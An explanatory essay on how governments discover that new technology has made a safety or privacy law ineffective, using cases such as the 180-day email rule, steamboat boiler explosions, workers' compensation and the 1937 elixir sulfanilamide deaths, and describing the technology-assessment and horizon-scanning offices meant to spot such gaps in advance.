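# How Governments Find Out That Technology Has Made a Safety Law Ineffective

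## What it means for a safety law to stop binding

A safety law is a rule that a government makes to protect people from harm. It may forbid a dangerous act, set a standard for a product or limit what officials can do to citizens. Such a law can become ineffective even while it remains in force and people comply with it, because a new technology brings the harm back in a way that lawmakers did not foresee. The result is a regulatory gap, meaning a harm that lawmakers intended a law to prevent, or that people would expect it to prevent, but that it no longer prevents because of a new technology. Governments have discovered such gaps by counting the dead after boiler explosions, by losing court cases, by paying offices to anticipate them and, in recent years, by reviewing their statutes for gaps created by artificial intelligence.

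A rule protects people only while three conditions hold. Its words must cover the harmful conduct. Its unstated assumptions must be true, for instance that a human performs the act or that copying is expensive. And somebody must be able to enforce it, which requires a way to notice breaches and a person to hold to account. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls it "disconnection" when a rule's words or assumptions no longer fit the technology.

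The US Congress passed a wiretap statute in 1968 to protect telephone calls against eavesdropping, but its wording did not cover some later technology. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out in *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) that the statute applied only to communications that the human ear could hear, and only on the lines of common carriers, the telephone companies that serve the general public. By then large corporations ran private telephone networks, and calls over them were not protected. The statute also largely did not cover email, because email makes no sound.

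Congress closed this gap with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which also set a new rule for stored email. The rule's wording still covered stored email after the assumption behind it had stopped being true. The rule protects privacy rather than physical safety, but drug and machinery laws can fail in the same way, and the official record of this case is unusually full.

### The 180-day email rule

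Under the 1986 Act, officials need a warrant to make a provider hand over an email that has been in storage for 180 days or less. A judge issues a warrant only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. For older mail, a subpoena is enough, and some agencies can issue one without asking a judge. Officials can also get a court order for older mail by showing only that it is relevant to an investigation.

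The House Judiciary Committee, in *Email Privacy Act* (2016), explained that users in 1986 could not store many messages, so Congress treated anything older than 180 days as abandoned. The Intercept (2016) reported that Kevin Yoder, a congressman who wanted to change the rule, told reporters that lawmakers had thought of mail left on a server as "like trash on a street corner".

It was reasonable for Congress to assume that people had abandoned mail older than six months. In the system the Senate Judiciary Committee described, an email company's computer held a message until the subscriber telephoned in to collect it, and providers often kept copies for about three months to guard against faults. A message still on the machine after six months would have been unusual, so the exception for old mail took little protection away from anyone. Congress could not measure whether an owner had given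 up a message, so it used the message's age as a proxy. A proxy is something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of the danger itself, which here was that officials would read mail its owner still cared about.

Then storage became cheap. Hotmail launched a decade after the Act, followed by Yahoo's email service in 1997 and Gmail in 2004, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2017). People began to leave years of correspondence on their providers' computers, so a message that was 180 days old could no longer be presumed abandoned. The exception for abandoned messages now covered most of a person's archive. The House Judiciary Committee described the result in *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 2000* (2000). Officials needed a warrant to take papers from a filing cabinet at home, however old the papers were, but they didn't need one to get the same words from a provider's computer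 after 180 days. They could lawfully use a subpoena instead.

The matter came to court in a fraud case against Steven Warshak, who ran a company near Cincinnati that sold herbal supplements. In October 2004 federal investigators asked his internet provider, NuVox, to start keeping copies of his mail, which it would otherwise have deleted once he downloaded it. They obtained about 27,000 messages with a subpoena in January 2005 and a court order in May, and never sought a warrant. The first copies were only a few months old. To get them, the government had argued that mail the user has already opened falls outside the warrant rule whatever its age, so the case did not strictly test the 180-day limit.

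In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government needs a warrant to obtain the contents of email stored by a commercial provider. It based this on the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The court reasoned that police need a warrant to open a sealed letter, even though any mail carrier could tear the envelope, and that an internet provider plays the same role for email as a post office does for letters. It therefore held the Stored Communications Act of 1986 unconstitutional so far as it permits the government to obtain such email without a warrant. The court still let the evidence against Warshak stand, because the agents had relied in good faith on a statute that nobody had yet challenged successfully under the Fourth Amendment.

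*Warshak* changed practice far more than it changed the law. It binds courts in four states, and in 2016 the House Judiciary Committee noted that no other federal appeals court had ruled the same way. The Justice Department nonetheless began using warrants for email in all criminal cases soon after the decision and made this its policy in 2013, though it can withdraw that policy. When members of Congress again proposed fixing the law in June 2026, Senator Ron Wyden said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026) that a single appeals court decision was all that kept the government from reading old email without a warrant.

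Congress has not changed the 180-day limit since 1986, but it has amended the section that contains it, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. The official notes to the U.S. Code list amendments in ten different years between 1988 and 2018. ZwillGen's statement that Congress has not amended the Act since 1986 is therefore true only of the limit. In 1994 Congress raised the standard for the court order, and in December 2016 it inserted a clause about courts-martial into the sentence that contains the limit. A copy of the U.S. Code current to the middle of 2026 has the same wording.

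### Assumptions that technology can break

Cheap storage upset an assumption about what is costly. Rules rest on assumptions of other kinds too, and new technology can make each of them false:

- That a human acts, and means to. The wiretap law forbids the intentional interception of a call. If a piece of software starts recording calls that nobody told it to record, a prosecutor may find no person who had the intention.
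- That an act is costly or difficult. To follow a car for a month, police once needed shifts of officers, which kept the practice rare. A GPS tracker does the job for almost nothing.
- That a list is complete. A ban that names ten poisons has no force against the eleventh, which a chemist invents the year after.
- That a test tracks the danger. A government may cap the size of a motorcycle's engine in order to cap its speed, until engineers get more speed out of the same size. Some recent AI laws depend on a proxy of this sort, the amount of computation that a developer used to train a model.
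- That somebody identifiable is responsible. Traffic law obliges a driver to stop after a collision. A car with no driver may leave the police with nobody to charge.

One technology can undermine several of these at once. The 180-day rule relied on an assumption about cost, and when that assumption failed, the proxy failed too.

### Failures with other causes

Many laws fail to protect people for reasons unrelated to changes in technology, and some are weak from the day they pass. For example, when officials wiretap a telephone call illegally, the wiretap statute bars the recording from court. But Congress did not extend that bar to email in 1986, as the House Judiciary Committee observed in its 2000 report.

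Other rules are sound, but officials disregard them. The 1986 Act requires the government to tell a customer when it obtains their email by subpoena, though it can postpone the notice for 90 days at a time. In Warshak's case, the investigators never renewed the postponement, yet they didn't notify him for more than a year. The government conceded the violation before the Sixth Circuit. Rewriting the notice rule would not fix this problem, because the investigators hadn't followed the existing one.

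There are also harms that no law has yet addressed. Mobile phones generate a record of their owners' movements, and in 2000 the House Judiciary Committee found no clear legal standard for when the government could collect it. This example is hard to classify, because a reader of the Fourth Amendment might have expected it to apply. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the amendment generally requires officials to get a warrant for seven days or more of such records. Whether the earlier period counts as a regulatory gap depends on which law one thinks should have covered it.

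Technology can also make a law obstruct people who do no harm, a problem lawyers call over-inclusion. In the 1980s, hobbyists used radio scanners to search the airwaves for public broadcasts, and cellular telephones put private calls on the same airwaves. Hobbyists complained that they could pick up a call by accident and fear prosecution. In response, senators changed the mental element of the offence from "willful" to "intentional", and the Senate Judiciary Committee made clear that accidental reception was not a crime. People hindered by over-inclusion know about it and have reason to complain. People who lose a law's protection, the main concern in what follows, often don't know they have lost it. For example, a person may never find out that an agency has read their old mail.

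### Detection lag and decision lag

The time between a technological change and a repaired law has two parts. Detection lag runs from the change until officials recognize that the law no longer protects people. Decision lag runs from that recognition until a repaired law is in force. The two lags need different remedies. Better monitoring can shorten detection lag, but it does not help when a legislature already knows about the problem and has not acted.

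For the email rule, the length of each part depends on what counts as recognition. In the table, the start is Hotmail's launch in 1996.

| Official recognition | Detection lag | Decision lag to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House committee report, October 2000 | 4 years | 26 years, still running |
| *Warshak* ruling, December 2010 | 14 years | 16 years, still running |
| Justice Department testimony, 2013 | 17 years | 13 years, still running |

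There is a good case for the earliest date, 2000. In a report that year, the House Judiciary Committee quoted a White House working group's warning that laws written before the internet was widely used might rest on assumptions about older technology, and it endorsed a bill to change the 180-day limit. But the bill would only have extended the limit to one year, so the committee saw that the number was too low but still accepted that mail loses its protection with age. Full recognition came later, in 2013, when Justice Department attorney Elana Tyrangiel told House lawmakers that there was "no principled basis" for treating older and newer mail differently, according to *Electronic communications privacy act modernization reform*, a news account on techyes.

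Missing data and slow litigation delayed detection. Officials have to file detailed reports on wiretaps, but the committee found in 2000 that no public data existed on how often the government obtained stored email, so nobody outside government could see that the exception was growing. The bill would have required annual counts. Litigation was slow because a judge has to wait for someone to bring a case. Nearly six years passed between the first subpoena for Warshak's mail and the ruling, and in that time the full court threw out an earlier decision in his favour as premature. *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (Brookings, 2026) gives similar intervals between search and decision for Supreme Court cases on new surveillance methods: more than nine years for a thermal imager, more than six for a GPS tracker and almost five for the contents of a mobile phone.

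Decision lag occurs when lawmakers already know that a law is out of date. According to Brookings, Congress in 1986 expected the Act to need updating after a decade, perhaps two, and members have introduced bills to modernise it in every Congress for the past 15 years. In April 2016, a bill to require a warrant for stored mail of any age passed the House Judiciary Committee by 28 votes to 0 and the full House by 419 to 0. Fortune's *Email Privacy Bill Unanimously Passes U.S. House* (2016) predicted that the result would put pressure on the Senate. According to the law firm Hunton, the bill died there in a dispute over amendments, and even its Senate sponsors withdrew their support. The House passed the bill again by voice vote in February 2017, and the last action ProPublica records is its referral to a Senate committee the next day.

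Suzan DelBene and Warren Davidson introduced the *Email Privacy Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 22 May 2026. The bill was still in committee in August, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's page *Email Privacy Act*.

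## Repair after deaths: boilers, factories and medicines, 1816–1938

American governments of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries did not routinely check whether old rules still suited new machines and products. They usually learned that a rule had failed when people got hurt. A steamboat explosion is easy to notice, unlike a search of old email, but governments still took years to replace the failed rules.

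### Steamboat boilers

Boilers began to explode on American steamboats in about 1816, when no federal safety law covered the boats. Passengers relied on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, under which a victim could sue a negligent owner, and on owners' interest in not losing their boats. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes the historian Louis Hunter's estimate that explosions had killed some 3,270 people by 1848.

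Self-interest did not protect passengers, because owners and crews didn't know what made boilers explode. The pumps that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat stopped. Crews kept the fires going at the dock to save time, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Rivermen knew that explosions were linked to low water in the boiler, but not why. Some engineers had apprenticed for only three months.

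Congress first considered the problem in 1824, after the Aetna exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. Members of the House discussed banning high-pressure engines, but according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, they had little time left in the session and almost no information about boilers, and the resolution did not pass. In the years up to 1832, low-pressure boilers, mostly on eastern boats, injured more people than high-pressure ones did, so a ban would have left much of the danger in place.

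The information came after a worse accident in 1830, when the Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House told the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 its team ran experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the common belief that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded, and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. Yet the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. The findings reached a wider audience in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a printing of 10,000.

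In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The Senate had already passed a boiler bill, and the disaster moved the House to act. The resulting Act of 1838 didn't work. It required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria. An inspector's only pay was a five-dollar fee from the boat's owner, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn almost nothing about a boiler's strength just by looking at it. To help victims sue, the Act also made an explosion itself evidence of negligence. Few sued, partly because many owners couldn't afford to pay damages.

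*Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper on the two Acts, attributes Congress's hesitation to owners' opposition, disagreement about causes, and doubt about whether the federal government could interfere with private property at all. By 1852 western owners themselves wanted a better inspection system, provided the government paid for it.

The Steamboat Act of 1852 created a federal inspection service, whose inspectors could license engineers and pilots. Each year they had to test boilers by filling them with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, which was itself limited to 110 pounds per square inch. Builders had to use iron plate stamped with its quality. Every boat needed safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. The U.S. Congress also barred officials from issuing a licence or other papers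 to a passenger steamboat until it complied. Boats without passengers stayed under the 1838 system for many years.

To assess the Acts, Langlois and colleagues compared deaths on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crews travelled. Their yearly figures average about 0.30 deaths per million person-miles for 1825–32, 0.10 for 1845–52 and 0.03 for 1853–60. Risk therefore fell by about two thirds before Congress passed an effective law, as boatbuilders improved their machinery, and by about 70 per cent afterwards.

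The second fall went beyond the earlier trend. Langlois and colleagues calculated that if the trend from before the Act had continued, there would have been 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853. The actual figure was 0.0022. By 1860 the projected figure had fallen to 0.0037, while the actual figure was 0.0022, which suggests that the Act partly brought forward improvements that were coming anyway. Boats were also adopting pumps that kept feeding the boiler at the dock, so inspection may not account for the whole fall. Langlois and colleagues detected no effect of the 1838 Act in their regressions, although yearly death rates dropped after it.

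### Factory injuries and "cultural lag"

The law on injuries at work also relied on people looking after themselves. An injured worker could get money from an employer only by proving negligence. Even then, judges rejected the claim if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had also been careless, or had been hurt because of a fellow worker's mistake. English and American courts developed this last defence, the fellow-servant rule, in cases of 1837 and 1841.

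These defences did little harm in a small workshop, where the tools were simple, accidents were few, and a worker knew the master and the other hands. In a mechanised plant or on a railway, a worker could lose an arm through the mistake of a co-worker they had never met, and the fellow-servant rule still defeated the claim. According to *Social Insurance*, a book from the years when employers' liability was still the law, judges presumed that workers would avoid dangerous jobs unless the wages compensated for the risk. The law also seemed to rest on the assumption that workers would spend the extra wages on insurance.

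The sociologist William Ogburn used this case as his main example when he proposed the idea of "cultural lag" in 1922. He divided a society's culture into material culture, such as machines and factories, and "adaptive culture", the customs and laws by which people adjust to it. He argued that machines usually change first and that the old rules remain for years after they stop fitting the conditions. To measure a lag, he described how well the old rule suited the old conditions, showed that it suited the new ones worse, and dated the changes in the conditions and the rule.

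Dating the change in conditions was hard because nobody had counted early accidents. Ogburn estimated accidental deaths in 1870 by applying the 1913 rate, about one per thousand a year, to the 3.5 million men who worked in manufacturing, transport and trade. The result, 3,500 deaths, seemed to him enough to call for a new law. From this and the growth of railways, coal and iron, he concluded that conditions had changed between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states had workers' compensation by about 1915, so he put the law's lag at about half a century.

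Ogburn's starting date is the weak point, because how many deaths call for a new law is a matter of judgement, and he had to use a later generation's death rate. He also measured how long American states took to adopt one particular remedy. No country had tried that remedy on a national scale until Germany introduced it in 1884, partway through the half-century he counted as delay. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked his idea as subjective, and argues that it survived because it let social scientists take sides on social questions while appearing impartial.

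The evidence that the old law had failed by 1900 is much firmer, because state officials had begun to count who got paid. New York's labour department investigated 902 accidents and found that 44 per cent of the injured received nothing, not even medical expenses. An official commission in Illinois found that only 53 per cent of those who received compensation got it within two years.

Legislatures had started to respond before then. Alabama weakened the fellow-servant rule in 1885, and other states followed slowly, while some judges narrowed the defences on their own. Workers' compensation laws went further by making the employer pay a set amount for each kind of injury, without anyone having to prove fault. Courts struck down early versions in Maryland, Montana and New York. *Workmen's Compensation*, an early treatise, names New Jersey's law, in force from 4 July 1911, as the first general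 one to survive a constitutional test and take effect. By January 1922 all but six of the 48 states had such laws.

That speed is hard to reconcile with a theory that law is slow by nature. Fishback and Kantor (1996), in *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States 1900-1930*, attribute it to employers, workers and insurers all coming to expect to gain from a fixed scheme. In the decade before 1910, accident risk rose, legislatures passed new liability statutes and courts cut back employers' defences, so employers could no longer predict what an injury would cost them.

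Pavalko (1989), in *State Timing of Policy Adoption*, studied when states adopted workers' compensation, using event-history analysis, a statistical method that estimates what makes an event come sooner or later. States adopted it sooner if they had more lawsuits over work accidents, higher productivity, or more workers outside farming than in it. Organised business and labour made no difference to the speed of adoption. That fits poorly with an interest-group explanation, but both studies link the change to litigation, and the old system was replaced when it became troublesome for the people who had benefited from it.

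### Medicines

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 required truthful labels and set standards of purity and strength. A truthful label is little help to someone buying a new synthetic drug whose effects nobody has studied. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the Act, officials could not remove an inherently dangerous drug from the market, and they had to show intent to defraud to prove that a label was legally false.

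Officials knew about these weaknesses well before a disaster brought them to public attention. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) lists hearings beginning in December 1933, when a Senate subcommittee took up a new drug law. The FDA exhibited dangerous and worthless products in a display that a reporter called "The American Chamber of Horrors". Every product in it was legal, according to the FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*. The bill to replace the 1906 Act still sat in Congress for five years. Political scientists call this policy drift, in which a law achieves less and less while its text stays the same.

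In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted sulfanilamide, a new drug for streptococcal infections, in liquid form. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and no law required a toxicity test (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

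Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide", starting in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. A New York physician alerted the FDA on 14 October. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and with help from state and local officials they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons made. The rest killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

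The FDA could seize the drug only because its name was false. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this product contained none. Ballentine notes that the agency would have had no legal power to recover the drug if the company had called it a "solution". The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained of having to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding". President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, eight months after the first reports. The act required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

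### The three lags

In this section, a problem counts as recognized from the date of the earliest official act that acknowledged it. Those acts were the House's discussion of 1824 for boilers, Alabama's statute of 1885 for factories, and the Senate hearings of 1933 for medicines.

| Case | Start of the problem | Repaired law | Detection lag | Decision lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1816 | 1852 | 8 years | 28 years |
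| Factory injuries | 1850–70 | 1911 (first lasting state law) | 15–35 years | 26 years |
| Medicines | After 1906 | 1938 | Up to 27 years | 5 years |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. The start date of the factory problem is Ogburn's estimate. The 1906 Act never required safety tests, so new technology did not cause all of its failure. If the weak law of 1838 counts as the repair for boilers, the decision lag for boilers halves to 14 years.

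Whichever dates are used, officials knew about all three problems for years before they fixed them. The Moselle exploded 14 years after the House first discussed boilers, and the elixir went on sale almost four years after the Senate's first hearings. These disasters mainly shortened the decision lag, by speeding up bills that already existed.

Hunter thought that legislatures were moved by "the shock of individual disasters" close to home, rather than by any calculation of overall risk. The 1852 Act fits his view, since it passed when travel was already far safer per mile than in the 1820s. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act passed. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply only about 390 explosion deaths on the western rivers in 1851 and 1852 combined, so either many of the 700 died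 elsewhere or the number is too high.

### Cases that leave no bodies

Boilers, factories and the elixir are standard examples because many people died, which makes them a poor sample for judging how slow law usually is. When an old rule still works for a new machine, or a court extends it to cover one, there is no disaster and historians have little to write about. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* calls it a commonplace among scholars that new regulatory statutes follow crises, so a list of such statutes will mostly contain laws that came too late.

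The sample also omits failures that nobody noticed. The elixir was about as easy to trace as a poison can be, because it was a single branded product that caused an unusual set of symptoms and killed within one to three weeks. Even so, inspectors had to search for the deaths. A South Carolina doctor told one inspector that he had given the medicine to five people and none had died. The inspector asked around town and learned that four of the doctor's patients were dead. He found one patient's bottle on the man's grave, where the family had left it by custom.

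Other harmful medicines of the period caused no comparable alarm. Campbell listed dinitrophenol, which was still killing and blinding people years after it came on the market, and cinchophen, a rheumatism remedy that damaged the liver. Liver failure has many possible causes, and each doctor sees only a few cases. Waiting for deaths works worst when the harm is slow, rare or easy to blame on something else, and it doesn't work at all for harms that don't kill, such as lost privacy.

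### Attempts to measure the lag

Measuring many technologies in the same way would give a better answer, but *Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of notes from 2013, says that hardly any researchers compile data on the time from an innovation to its regulation. The notes offer rough estimates instead. In a comment, a reader adds aviation, where 23 years passed between the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 and the first federal statute in 1926.

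*How Long Does It Take For Copyright Law To Catch Up* (Rosenblatt and Singer, 2026) measures the delay more systematically, though for copyright law rather than safety law. It covers six technologies that disrupted the music business. For each, it measures the time from when the technology became a mass medium, which could be years after its invention, to the last court decision or statute that significantly changed the law on it.

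| Technology | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Phonograph records | 1901–1971 | 70 |
| Radio | 1924–1995 | 71 |
| Home taping | 1966–1984 | 18 |
| Digital files | 1999–2011 | 12 |
| Interactive streaming | 2001–2018 | 17 |
| User-generated content services | 2005–2013 | 8 |

Rosenblatt and Singer conclude that the law's lag behind technology has generally shrunk, but they warn against reading much into so few cases. A technology that arrived in 2005 also could not have a 70-year lag by 2026, however slow the law was, and a new statute could still change its measured lag. The measurement depends on which legal change is taken as the end point. For services such as YouTube, the lag is eight years, or 14 if counted to the European Union's 2019 copyright directive.

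The 70-year lag for records also includes a quick repair. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a player-piano roll was not a copy of the music, so roll makers owed composers nothing. Congress reversed the ruling within a year. The rest of the lag concerned a separate question, whether a recording deserved its own copyright. More than a dozen bills on it failed as record companies, broadcasters, publishers and the musicians' union fought over the terms. Some of the shorter lags ended for reasons that had little to do with law. For example, the music industry stopped pressing for rules on home taping once the compact disc drew buyers away from cassettes.

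Unlike the evidence above, research on medicines separates the time it takes to notice a problem from the time it takes to act, although it covers decisions about single products, not changes to statutes. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) searched regulators' records, medical databases and textbooks for medicines that left the market between 1950 and 2013 with deaths as a stated reason. They found 95 and recorded the year of launch, the first reported death and the first withdrawal in any country for each.

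The first reported death came sooner after launch for more recent drugs, but the delay from that report to withdrawal showed no consistent change over 60 years. Of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, 38 per cent were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death and 47 per cent after more than two years. Some of that delay may have been reasonable, because the evidence in 83 per cent of all cases came from reports on individual patients, which seldom prove that a drug was the cause.

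The method tends to make recent delays look short, because a drug launched in 2000 could be included only if the deaths and the withdrawal both came within 13 years. Onakpoya and colleagues still found no shortening, which makes the result more convincing. A larger review, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, measured the delay from the first report of any harmful reaction, fatal or not. The median delay was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Drugs whose harms were discovered sooner were not withdrawn any faster after the discovery.

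## Offices that look ahead, from 1972 to 2026

Since the 1970s some governments have funded offices to find gaps in the law before anyone gets hurt. These offices study new technologies, estimate their effects and tell lawmakers or regulators what may need to change. A good office shortens detection lag, in the best case to zero, but someone still has to act on its findings.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

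In the 1960s, members of the US Congress complained that they knew too little to judge the technical programmes the executive branch proposed. One senator objected that committees often took advice from the same scientists who would spend the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In October 1972, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to supply "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The office received no money for another year, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996).

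The chair of any congressional committee could ask the Office of Technology Assessment for a study. So could the Office's board, which included six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the two parties. Congress capped the staff at 143 from the mid-1980s, so the Office relied heavily on contractors and outside experts. Its reports laid out options without recommending one. In just over two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the Office's online archive, holds more than 100,000 pages of them.

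The Office's October 1985 study of the 1968 wiretap law, *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties*, concluded that legal protection for email was weak, ambiguous or non-existent. Congress closed this gap a year later by passing the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, and the Senate Judiciary Committee cited the study's conclusion in its report on the Act. But the Act also contained the 180-day rule, which cheap storage later undermined.

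Critics most often complained that the Office was slow. Participants in a 2018 workshop recalled that a report could take 18 months or more to publish, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often arrived after Congress had decided. Supporters replied that staff also gave briefings and testimony, and that many reports stayed useful for decades. Some Republicans also thought the Office was biased, especially after it criticised President Reagan's planned missile shield. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman, later answered that the Office had simply seen that the shield would not work as claimed.

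Congress cut off the Office's money in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink the government. The House debated mainly whether the Office duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible, admitted that the Office "has done a good job" but said other agencies could do its work. One of them, now called the Government Accountability Office, published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so US law still provides for the Office, though it has had no money since February 1996. The House voted $6 million to revive it in 2019, but the final spending act left the money out.

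### Collingridge's dilemma

Late reports were partly a management problem, but the British scholar David Collingridge described a deeper difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

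The dilemma applies to the email rule. In 1986 Congress could easily have chosen a different rule for stored mail, but Hotmail was still ten years away, and an office reporting then would have had little evidence to show. By 2016 the harm was so obvious that a report would have given Congress no new information, and the attempt to fix the rule still failed in the Senate.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse, and to keep looking for signs that they had been wrong. He did not think better prediction would solve the problem. Modern offices mostly agree. The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses food risks for the European Union, says on its page *Emerging risks and horizon scanning* that foresight aims to widen the range of futures that people prepare for, not to "get the future right".

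### A horizon scan, step by step

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of developments that may matter to policy. The regulation that founded EFSA in 2002 requires it to look for "emerging risks". An emerging risk can be a newly identified hazard to which people, animals or plants may be significantly exposed. It can also be a known hazard to which they have unexpectedly become more exposed or more susceptible. EFSA has one procedure for specific food hazards and another for broader, longer-term signals, and both draw on the same experts. Together they work roughly like this:

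1. **Collect.** Experts from 28 countries meet twice a year and propose issues, and a stakeholder group does the same. EFSA staff also read outside reports. Bottex and Maggiore (2026), in *EFSA Horizon Scanning*, list 13 sources reviewed for the second half of 2025, among them a European Commission foresight report and a Hackaday article on whether radiation in space could usefully mutate seeds.
2. **Filter.** Staff look for issues that fall within EFSA's remit and that neither its current work nor existing regulation covers. These criteria appear in slides by Bottex (2025), in *Horizon Scanning Updates*.
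3. **Assess.** Someone writes up the issue in a standard briefing note. Experts consider how new it is, how sound the evidence is, how soon it could matter, and how large and severe the harm could be. They then decide whether it is an emerging risk, is not one, or needs more information.
4. **Rank.** In principle the most serious issues should come first. In practice EFSA had no consistent ranking when Donohoe, Garnett and colleagues (2018), in *Emerging risks identification on food and feed*, reviewed its procedure for food hazards.
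5. **Decide.** For a broader signal, staff look for partners in other agencies, work out what skills they would need and judge whether the science is mature enough to regulate with. A Preparedness Council then decides, and EFSA may update its strategy.

Most issues drop out before the end of the process. The 2025 figures below come from *2025 EFSA Annual Report Emerging Risks and Horizon Scanning Activities* (Georgiev, Chobanov and colleagues, 2026).

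| Stage | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Issues considered | 65 | 55 |
| Issues characterised | 38 | 25 |
| Issues judged to be emerging risks | 7 | 4 |

Experts characterised 25 issues in 2025 and set aside 17 as needing more information. All four emerging risks were known hazards with new or greater exposure. One was Cafodos, a mixture that keeps spoiled fish looking fresh. Another was a poison in home-fermented corn, which had caused a fatal poisoning in North America. These are useful warnings, but neither involves a new technology making an old rule ineffective. The closest case was packaging made from plants and other natural materials, because the rules for checking that it complies with the law are underdeveloped.

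The longer-term procedure came closer to finding a regulatory gap. Researchers had shown that AI tools can design protein imitations of known toxins that screening software fails to recognise. EFSA staff checked the agency's food safety guidance against such proteins. Assessors normally compare a new food with a familiar one, so they implicitly assume that the new food has relatives people have long eaten safely. A protein designed from scratch by a computer may have no such relatives.

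The staff found that the guidance was "not fully adequate" in three areas. Assessors have no validated way to predict most allergic reactions to such proteins. The guidance also does not cover organisms built with artificial biochemical parts, which might break down into harmful substances. The new proteins might also upset nutrition, for instance by changing how much of a nutrient the body absorbs. Bottex and Maggiore add that some of these products fall outside the traditional definition of a genetically modified organism. EFSA identified these gaps without waiting for illnesses to occur. In its July 2026 report, it was still looking for partners to follow up on the signal.

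### Britain's two bodies and the OECD

According to the 2018 review, EFSA's founders never meant to set up a system that required particular people to act on emerging risks. EFSA assesses risks, and others decide what to do about them. Donohoe and colleagues found that nobody had defined who was responsible for following up an issue after EFSA identified it.

Britain's Regulatory Horizons Council is a committee of outside experts that advises the government on which rules to reform for new technologies. Under a charter the Council published in February 2026 (Regulatory Horizons Council, 2026), the government must publish a reply to the Council's recommendations within three months, with a timetable for those it accepts and reasons for those it rejects. The Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit founded in October 2024, is responsible for making sure that accepted recommendations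 are carried out.

Some of the Council's advice has led to action. In 2021 it advised that environmental and workplace safety agencies should regulate fusion power plants, without the licensing system built for nuclear reactors. Parliament exempted the plants from nuclear site licensing in the Energy Act 2023. The Council had spotted this over-inclusion before anyone had built a commercial fusion plant. A later report on quantum technologies had a modest result. It led to a forum in which regulators coordinate their work on them, according to the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) in its account of its first year, but the forum changes no rules.

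Both bodies mainly look for rules that hold back new products. Under its charter, the Council aims to support "the rapid and safe introduction of technological innovations". The government sets the Council's programme each year, though the Council can suggest more topics. In its first year, the Office consulted more than 150 businesses about regulatory barriers. Consulting businesses is unlikely to reach people who don't know that a rule has stopped protecting them.

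The Office has nonetheless supported one exercise that can find gaps of either kind, a "sandbox", which is a controlled setting where firms and regulators can try out a product or a set of rules. Several companies want to launch spacecraft that inspect, refuel or remove other satellites, but British licensing rules did not clearly provide for such missions. In the sandbox, the companies and regulators worked through how to license one and identified where the rules fell short.

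The Office began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which no longer exists. Since July 2026 a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade has covered both science and business. At the October Budget the government revived the Better Regulation Executive to help cut the administrative cost of regulation to business by 25 per cent, as Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) reported. Ministers also plan a Regulation for Growth Bill, which would let more firms test products in controlled settings.

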